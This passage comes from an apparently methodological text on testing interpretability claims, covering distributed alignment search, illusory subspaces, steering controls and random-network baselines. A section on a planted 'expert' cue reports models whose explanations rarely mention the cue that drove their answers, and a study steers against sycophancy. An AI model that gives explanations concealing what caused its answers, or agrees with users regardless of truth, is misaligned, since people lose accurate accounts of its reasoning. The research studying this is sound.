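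Such departures are common. Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and distributed alignment search all produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. This doesn't refute the results from these methods. If all later weights map the unnatural part of a state to zero, that part can't affect the answer, so whether a departure matters depends on what the researcher is claiming.

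### Training a subspace to pass

Patching a whole state replaces everything that differs between two prompts, including the city, the country and the landmark. Researchers testing a claim about the city alone want to replace only the part of the state that encodes it. Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find that part by training.

The researcher first writes the interpretation as a small algorithm, such as "look up the landmark's city, then answer with it", and chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions. Next come pairs of prompts. If the base prompt is about the Colosseum and the source prompt about the Louvre, the algorithm implies that swapping the city should turn "Rome" into "Paris". For a single direction $d$ of length 1, the patch is

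$$\tilde h = h_b + d\,d^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states in the base and source runs. Everything at right angles to $d$ keeps its base value. Training starts from a random $d$ and adjusts it, with the model's weights frozen, to make "Paris" more probable after the patch. Finally, the researcher patches along the trained direction on new pairs and counts how often the model gives the predicted answer, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

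DAS training optimises the same prediction that is supposed to test the interpretation. Severity applies to the whole procedure, including the search, as it did for the researcher who steered with 40 directions and reported the one that worked. DAS searches a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the relevant false pass rate is the probability that this search would find a successful direction even if the network didn't represent the city at that place.

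Testing on pairs held out from training lowers this rate for one kind of error. A direction that exploits some peculiarity of the Louvre and the Colosseum will probably fail on the Prado and the Parthenon. But a direction that reaches the answer through a path the model doesn't normally use will also pass on new landmarks if that path works for every landmark.

### A disconnected part and a dormant part

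Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. It takes a number $x$ and returns it unchanged:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Unit 3 carries $x$ to the output. Unit 1 also holds $x$ but is disconnected, meaning the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

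Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching unit 1 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching unit 2 changes nothing because that unit is 0 in both runs.

Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $d$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,d = (2, 2, 0)$ to the base state. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The difference in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one. This works for every pair of numbers, so the direction would score 100% on any held-out set, although it doesn't include the unit that carries the number.

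Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Certain heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name-movers use this signal to output the other name. Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction on the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, for which earlier circuit research had found no significant role. The training pairs differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch would make the model rank the repeated, wrong name above the right one. They tested the direction on new names, objects, places and templates, and scored each patch by the percentage drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A 100% drop means the right name no longer has a higher logit than the wrong one.

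| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

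The correct name leads by about 3.5 on average. Patching the whole MLP raised this lead slightly, but patching one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of it. Most of that reduction depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix discards.

Such directions are easy to find because an MLP is likely to contain both ingredients. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers into the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Some of these will vary with the order of the names, because the MLP reads a stream that contains the signal. The output matrix can also write the signal's direction into the stream, even if it normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in most MLPs that lie between a component that sends a signal and one that receives it. When they replaced the MLP's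 weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. An MLP that had learned nothing would have passed the test, so the false pass rate here must be high.

The direction in the residual stream had much better support. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors, and the heads known to send the signal write to it. These checks concern how the signal enters the direction and how later heads read it, neither of which the training had directly optimised.

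### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They also object to removing a direction's disconnected part as a test, because the test would also reject the right answer in the three-unit network. The direction (0, 0, 1) contains (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because $2 \cdot (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

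We get that fifth only if we leave the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5 when its remainder is rescaled. The output reads only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves a multiple of it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps two fifths of its effect, more than the genuine one. The test therefore can't tell the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network. It has more power in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix reads 768 directions.

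Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, in a model that gets over 90% of them right, and they count this as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. This defence is reasonable for GPT-2, where the average logit difference is large to begin with.

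In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change a model's answers about facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues' third objection is that this shows only that the model can return the source prompt's answer. They say such a direction would probably fail on other facts.

The two sides agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got accuracies of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the stream. The two sides disagree about how to interpret a direction that works when patching the whole component has no effect. Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, which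 patching the whole MLP couldn't reveal. They find this unlikely because the effect doesn't depend on the MLP's learned weights, and many MLPs would have to contain such signals. Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) treat the case as a successful edit that fails to identify the natural mechanism.

Stating the claim explicitly resolves much of the disagreement. The result supports the claim that some state of this MLP could shift the model towards the wrong name, but it hardly supports the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to pass on the order of the names, because random weights passed the same test.

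### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this dispute into something researchers can measure in any network. It compares each learned direction with whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no learning, so its effect, $G$, is what the network itself passes on from there when the input changes. The paper expresses effects as multiples of $T$, the effect of switching the entire input. At the last layer's final position, $G$ equals $T$ because everything that determines the next token passes through that state.

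Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two states. If we ignore terms of second and higher order in $\Delta$, patching the whole state changes $z$ by $w^\top \Delta$, with the gradient $w$ taken halfway between the two states. Now split $\Delta$ into parts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ at right angles. Then

$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top \Delta_1 + w^\top \Delta_2,$$

so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the other part moves the output back.

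For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of 1.207. The rest of the change is (0.146, −0.354), with an effect of −0.207. The learned part has a larger effect than the whole patch because it moves the second coordinate, which the change of input doesn't affect. It doesn't isolate the variable any better, since patching along $\Delta$ itself has an effect of exactly 1.

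If the gradient is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching only along the direction halfway between the two axes has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues' illusion has this form, in which the first number doesn't affect the output and the second doesn't change with the input.

When all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change of the state, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

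$$\frac{\text{maximum}}{\text{whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the last layer was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3. In the three-unit network, the best direction would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the source input produces only 5.

Where training ends up in this range depends on the loss. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable and so favours directions with larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the last layer on 90 tasks in 14 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the median effect per model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. Starting from the same initial directions, a squared-error loss that aimed at $T$ produced effects that differed from it by a median of 3.0%. A third loss, which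 compared the patched model's next-token probabilities with those of the source run, gave medians from 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$. Only the loss differed, so it accounts for most of the excess.

Testing on held-out pairs didn't remove the excess. On new IOI sentence templates with two names, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases. New pairs remove effects specific to the training examples, but not a shift that works for all pairs. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences differed from the training sentences in construction or template, so changing the inputs more can help.

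Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Most of DAS's effects at these 4,300 places were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$.

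In a movie review containing the phrase "I cherished it", whole-state patching at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.10 times $T$, compared with 0.86 for the DAS direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values in the base run, the DAS effect fell to 0.09. The learned direction had worked mostly by making later positions attend more to "cherished", which the word's real state hardly did. Across all the places, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

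These findings affect published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating linguistic variables, had ranked DAS first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mixed up the base and source positions on 19 of its 29 tasks. After they corrected the code, probes and differences of means came close to whole-state patching, and only DAS consistently scored above it. DAS's lead is therefore not evidence that it locates the variables better.

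The check that they propose has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to it, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

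They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. All of this takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

The check measures the size of an effect and can't show that a direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and the check doesn't detect the problem. Conversely, the well-supported direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. The first-order theory is also less accurate inside the network, where DAS sometimes exceeded the predicted maximum, though the check doesn't depend on the theory. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching along a direction, not steering, and they warn that their numbers don't carry over to steering.

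### Maps that fit any network

The usual form of DAS applies only a rotation to the activations before swapping some of the coordinates. Some researchers suspect that networks also encode variables in non-linear ways, which a rotation would miss. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines what happens when any invertible function can replace the rotation.

They proved that with an unrestricted map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different states, that every output is reachable from some state at each layer, and that the network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps. Passing the test with such a map therefore gives no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

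The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps, including on networks that can't do the task. On IOI, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights. This is possible because a random network still preserves information about its input. A flexible map can learn to compute the answer from that information and then construct a state that makes the network output it, so the network itself contributes little to solving the task.

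A model with 410 million parameters began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps. A large non-linear map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, and even before the first step, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on this evidence but say they can't justify the preference formally. A linear map may fail to find a variable that the network does encode, if the encoding is non-linear.

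Testing on new inputs was more useful here than it had been against dormant pathways. The flexible maps' perfect scores came from new sentences with familiar names. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the maps scored poorly, which suggests that they had memorised how to handle particular names.

### Restrictions that let a wrong interpretation fail

A researcher can choose the direction without looking at the outcome, for example by taking the difference between average states on Paris and Rome prompts. Because no search selected this direction for producing "Paris", a pass is stronger evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along such differences had about 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching inside the network. This figure excludes IOI, where their comparison didn't apply. For steering, the researcher should fix $\alpha$ in advance so that the state's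 value along $v$ stays within its range on real prompts.

If training is necessary, a linear map with few dimensions has less room to solve the task itself, but even a single direction can still produce an excess. Training the map to match the effect of whole-state patching prevents this. Inside the network, directions trained this way ended close to $G$.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps patched states close to the average of natural states with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural states without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, training only on a version of the penalty cut the departure from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure of distance, and the resulting maps also worked better on classes not used in training. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely, but a small departure can still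 activate one.

The location of the patch matters too. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream rather than the inside of an MLP, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through the residual stream, so a signal can't bypass the patch there. They also recommend checking more than the final answer. If a direction carries the order of the names, known heads should write to it and the name-mover heads should respond to it. Training the direction on the final answer doesn't guarantee either.

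The researcher can also repeat the entire fitting procedure on a network with random weights. If the result passes the test there too, then passing on the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned. When nothing is fitted, random and shuffled directions serve as similar controls.

None of these restrictions separates the city from the country, because the difference between average states on Paris and Rome prompts contains both.

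## Choosing controls that lack only the claimed content

When an intervention changes the output as predicted, part of the change may come from the content that the interpretation names, and part from everything else the intervention did to the network. Researchers separate the two with a control, which should match the real intervention in everything that could produce the effect except the claimed content. The evidence is the difference between them, which Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, writes as

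$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on the content $C$ and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control. If a patch meant to change the city raises "Paris" over "Rome" by 6, and a control raises it by 4 (invented figures), only the remaining 2 supports the claim about the city. Whole-state patching shows how large a learned direction's effect can credibly be, whereas a control shows how large it would be without the content.

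No control lacks only the claimed content. Eftekharizadeh therefore asks researchers to match the properties most likely to affect the result, remove the claimed content, and then measure and report the remaining differences.

### Random directions

The simplest control for steering is a random direction of the same length, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered the small model Qwen 3.5-2B along a direction that separates English from Chinese text. Steering at one layer made 99.4% of the characters in answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of equal length, so general disturbance can't explain the difference.

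A random direction is a weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses. It would almost never make a model answer in French, whether the "French" direction represents the language of the context or merely promotes French words.

A random direction is not always neutral either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, along the probe's direction while it wrote 100 stories per condition. The table shows the change in the percentage of these "social" events, compared with no steering.

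| Steering | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 points | +26.1 points |
| Away from social events | −24.4 points | −32.7 points |
| Random direction | −6.6 points | −7.8 points |

At strength 16, subtracting the random direction's effect raises the first figure to +23.7 and shrinks the second to −17.8. Without this control, a researcher who only steered away from social events would have overstated the specific effect by more than a third. Jung and colleagues used a single random direction, which they call a limited control, so they can't tell whether a shift of 7 points is typical. Unrelated directions have also altered the behaviour of a frontier-scale model.

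In other settings, random directions have almost no effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, steered Qwen2-7B along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. The model's error rate on 617 questions differed by 9.1 points between the two extremes of steering strength. The difference was 0.8 points for a random direction and 0.3 points for one at right angles to the learned direction. Researchers therefore have to measure the control's effect in each experiment.

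### Directions along which activations vary

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a purely random direction doesn't reflect this. Later layers may respond to any kind of change they regularly receive. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using as the control the difference between two activations from unrelated texts, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. If concepts correspond to directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of real concepts.

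*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar control for contrastive directions, which come from subtracting activations on texts without a concept from activations on texts with it. The control performs the same subtraction on randomly paired texts, which keeps the arithmetic and the natural variation and removes only the systematic difference in meaning. If the French direction has a much larger effect than the control directions, ordinary variation in the activations can't by itself explain that effect.

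A control direction for an unrelated concept tests a narrower rival explanation, that any meaningful direction would have worked. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense. They measured each effect as a percentage of the effect of patching in the states from a correct prompt at the steered layer and all later ones. The past-tense direction achieved 54%, and a random direction of the same length achieved 17.5%. But three other structured directions of that length achieved between 61% and 67%. With only the random control, the past-tense direction would have looked specific. In a Llama model that they steered to translate English into Spanish, the task direction did work selectively.

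How unrelated the concept should be depends on the claim. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B worked examples in English followed by a maths question in another language, and added a vector for that language to the activations. They compared it with vectors for other languages, all of the same length. The average accuracy over 12 languages was:

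| Vector | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | |
| The question's own language | 65.9% | 4.9 points |
| The most similar language | 63.6% | 2.6 points |
| The least similar language | 62.1% | 1.1 points |
| Random | 62.4% | 1.4 points |

The language's own vector adds 3.4 points more than the random vector and 2.3 points more than the most similar language's vector. The second difference is smaller because similar languages share some of the content. Subtracting the effect of Catalan's vector from that of Galician's leaves only what is particular to Galician. That comparison suits a claim about Galician, but it would be too strict for a claim that the vector represents a Romance language.

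### Shuffled labels

Computing a direction from labelled examples may produce one that affects the output whatever the labels mean. To check this, a researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. For the French direction, they would take the pairs of French and English sentences, swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs, and average the differences again. The texts, the layer and the arithmetic stay the same. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks applied the same idea to probes.

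In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared this control with two others. They steered Qwen3-14B along a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, and this moved their score by 4.23. They also tried 320 directions of each control type.

| Control directions | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Directions that beat the real one | Directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
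|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The real direction passed against the first two controls at the strict threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set. It failed against shuffled labels, with a p-value of 0.016 after correction for multiple tests. But a quarter of the shuffled directions still pointed largely the same way as the real one, and all four that beat it had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93. These controls still contained much of the content they were supposed to lack.

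The reason is geometrical. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and $u$ the real direction with length 1. Shuffling gives each $d_i$ a random sign before averaging over the $n$ pairs. The average then has a typical component of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)/\sqrt{n}$ along $u$, and a typical total length of $\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The cosine between the shuffled and the real direction therefore has a standard deviation of about

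$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}.$$

Since $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, collecting more pairs doesn't help. In the sycophancy experiment $A$ was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58.

The problem is worst when the model represents the concept most cleanly. If every French sentence differed from its English partner by the same vector, each shuffled direction would be either the real direction or its reverse after rescaling. About half the controls would then match the real effect, and a correct interpretation would fail the test. Swapping the labels in exactly half the pairs would prevent this, because the difference shared by all the pairs would cancel.

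In a second study, Luo and colleagues used such balanced swaps to test steering two models from English into French. The French direction outperformed all three types of control in both models, but these results failed a check that allowed slightly uneven odds for the swaps. The result makes it hard to attribute the French output to general disturbance. It doesn't show whether the direction represents the language of the context or promotes French words, because shuffling removes both.

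Averaging over shuffled directions can hide their effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), contrastive directions had a mean effect of 0.124 over 109 combinations of settings, while shuffled-label directions stayed near zero on average. But a shuffled direction is as likely to point against the real one as towards it, so large effects of opposite sign would also average out to zero. Comparing the real direction's effect with the whole spread of control effects is more informative. The paper does this, but with only 20 control directions per comparison, the result is descriptive, not a formal test.

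### The same analysis on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual statistical analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many spots at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking interpretations of neural networks in an equivalent way, by running the complete analysis on a network that can't contain the claimed mechanism.

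The researcher gives the network random weights, repeats every step, including any training of probes or directions, and records the score. After $B$ such networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on random network $b$. If none of 100 random networks scores as high as the trained one, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 0.048.

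*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe. The first kind used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews.

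The second kind predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may well contain this information too. But much of it is already available from the words themselves, so a comparison with guessing can't separate what the network computed from what was in its input.

The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model, Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before the first layer). The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network was clearly better than the random ones, so the trained layers add spatial information, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

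Comparison with a random network matters most when researchers train the direction or map used in the intervention. For example, distributed alignment search found a strong direction in an MLP with random weights. The comparison matters less for a fixed patch, because a random network usually can't do the task. A better result in the trained network than in a random one only weakly supports any particular interpretation, since training changes a network in many ways.

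A researcher can also reset a single layer or use a partly trained version of the model instead of randomising everything. Several such checks need no more than one run of the network per input.

| Control | Rival that a clear difference excludes |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of this size would do it |
| Direction from the natural spread of activations | Any ordinary variation in the activations would do it |
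| Direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction would do it |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting procedure creates the effect, whatever the labels mean |
| Same analysis on random weights | The analysis would succeed on any network of this design |

None of these controls rules out a correlated variable. If all the French texts were news reports and all the English ones were recipes, a direction that represents news rather than French would outperform every control in the table.

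### A planted cue

Eftekharizadeh used controls to examine how language models explain their own answers. The computation that produces an explanation may use whatever caused the answer, or it may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause by beginning each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with a sentence stating that an expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong.

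Without this cue, the models chose the named option about 22% of the time. Adding it raised that rate by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B, but the explanations attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases, respectively. These omissions don't settle the question, because a model could use the cue in producing its explanation without mentioning it.

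Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence for such a claim. Each has an alternative explanation that doesn't involve the cue's content, so each needs its own control.

| Evidence | Explanation without the cue's content | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | These components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
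| Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run in which the cue named another option |
| A direction predicts which option the cue named, and editing along it changes the explanation | The model encodes the cue there but doesn't use it | A direction fitted to shuffled cue labels, and a random one matched to the activations' covariance |

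The first kind of evidence looked promising on one set of questions, where the leading components had 2.4 times the effect of random ones. On a separate set, the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance. In another version of the measurement, a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. The method can detect a large effect when there is one. In an earlier trial with a different cue, 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of the cue's effect on the answer itself.

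Patching changed the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194. When the patched activations came from a run with the other cue, the change was 0.189, so about 97% of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh also compared the cue with a neutral sentence of the same token length, because deleting the cue would have shifted every later token. In that comparison, the part of the effect that depended on the cue was −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

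The third kind of evidence came closest to passing in the main experiment. On new questions, the fitted directions captured about 95% of the variation in activations caused by changing the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the component along the fitted direction moved the next-token probabilities 0.28% as far as changing the cue would have. This effect is very small, but its interval excluded zero, and it was larger than the effect of the covariance-matched random direction in all three repetitions. A researcher who used only the random direction as a control would have concluded that the explanation uses the cue. But the direction that the same procedure fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, and Eftekharizadeh had required this share to be below 50% even at the top of its 95% interval.

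Part of that 61 to 76% could come from the problem that Luo and colleagues found, if the shuffled directions still pointed partly towards the real one. Reporting their cosine similarity with the real direction would help settle this. Shuffling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so the real and shuffled directions differed in more than the cue's content. The result still shows that the effect wasn't good evidence for the claim, but it's weaker evidence that the claim is false. The direction had little effect in the other two models, with none measurable in Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue in Qwen3-8B.

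### Equal directions, unequal edits

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same test on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. This time the intervention replaced the state's component along the direction with the component it has under the other cue. The effect was 0.047% as large as that of changing the cue. It exceeded both controls in every repetition and met all the criteria.

But the real intervention had changed the state about three times as much as the shuffled control, and about twelve times as much as the covariance-matched one. All the directions had length 1, but that doesn't determine the size of the edit. If $h$ is the state under the original cue, $h'$ the state under the other cue and $v$ the direction, the replacement changes the state by

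$$\lvert (h' - h)^\top v \rvert.$$

The procedure fits a direction along which $h'$ and $h$ differ, so the edit along it is large. A control direction without the cue's content will usually give a smaller edit, which could have a smaller effect because of its size alone. Scaling up the control's edit to match would push the state to a value that neither cue produces. The effect could also depend on whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion rather than on which option the cue named, because that answer stayed fixed and changing the cue changed both.

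Removing the component of a state $h$ along a direction $v$ changes the state by $\lvert h^\top v \rvert$, which can differ even between directions of equal length. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled control's edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so differences in edit size don't explain why that control reproduced so much of the effect.

Even edits of equal size can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore match controls by their effect on unrelated prompts, which they measure as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. For a small push of size $c$ along $v$, this is approximately

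$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the state. If $v^\top F v$ is 4 for the French direction and 0.04 for a random one (invented figures), the random push has to be ten times as long to cause the same disturbance. With equal lengths, the random direction would have been a much weaker intervention, and the comparison would have favoured the French direction.

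### Fixing the control in advance

Researchers who choose a control after seeing the results can make a claim look stronger or weaker. Kirtane and Huang's figures would support a specific gain of 2.3 to 3.8 points, depending on which control one subtracts. Trying several controls, layers and strengths also gives a wrong interpretation several chances to pass.

Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 for developing the methods, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for a single final test. On the 298 questions, removing the cue's direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.18%, and the interval excluded zero. Neither control had a clear effect. On the final questions, the effect was −0.06%, and the interval included zero. A researcher who stopped after the 298 questions would have reported a specific effect that did not appear in the final test.

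A choice made in advance can still be a poor one. Eftekharizadeh picked each model's layer by how well the activations there predicted the cue, without looking at any intervention's effect. This favours early layers, such as layer 2 or 3, where the activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt. The explanation may depend on the cue at a later layer, in a form that the method didn't look for. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes from the failures only that the models' use of the cue is "not established".

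Luo and colleagues noticed only after their main experiment that the shuffled directions still resembled the real one. They could have used this to discard the control that the sycophancy direction had failed. Instead, they reported the resemblance and still counted the result as a failure, because they had fixed the controls and the threshold before seeing the data.

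## Choosing inputs on which the rivals disagree

A control can't rule out a correlated variable if it lacks that variable too. If all the French texts are news reports and all the English texts are recipes, the researcher also needs French recipes and English news reports. Patching also requires prompts for which the rival accounts predict different answers.

### From rivals to predictions

To find such prompts, the researcher can write each account as a small causal model. It needs a variable that the patched component might carry, and a rule by which later layers turn the variable's value into an answer. For the layer-10 MLP and its landmarks, three such models are:

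- City: the output carries the landmark's city, and later layers use it to answer whatever the prompt asks.
- Country: the output carries the country, and later layers name its capital if the prompt asks for a city.
- Word: the output raises the logit of the city's name, whatever the prompt asks.

The researcher then works out what each model would answer after the planned patch. A fourth column gives the network's original answer, which it would still give if the patch had no effect. In the table, the base prompt is always about the Colosseum.

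| Source prompt | Base prompt asks for | City | Country | Word | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre | the city | Paris | Paris | Paris | Rome |
| Milan Cathedral | the city | Milan | Rome | Milan | Rome |
| A church in Marseille | the city | Marseille | Paris | Marseille | Rome |
| A church in Marseille | the country | France | France | Marseille | Italy |

The researcher should discard the Louvre pair, because it can show that the patch does something but can't separate the three accounts. The last column shows a problem with the Milan pair. If the network still answers "Rome", the MLP may carry the country, or the researcher may have patched a place that carries nothing relevant. The church in Marseille avoids this problem, but the city and word accounts still predict the same answer for it. A second question, about the country, separates those two, because only the city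 account predicts "Marseille" for the first question and "France" for the second.

Uninformative pairs in a test can hide a failure. Suppose the country account is true, and a researcher who favours the city account tests it on 90 pairs like the Louvre one and 10 like the Marseille one. The network will give the city account's answer on all 90 Louvre pairs, so the wrong interpretation scores at least 90%. The city account would score close to zero on the Marseille pairs alone.

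Some benchmarks build such contrasts into their prompts. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues provide some source prompts that reorder the options and others that change their letters. A component that encodes the correct option's position should respond differently to these prompts than one that encodes its letter.

### Strong inference and double dissociation

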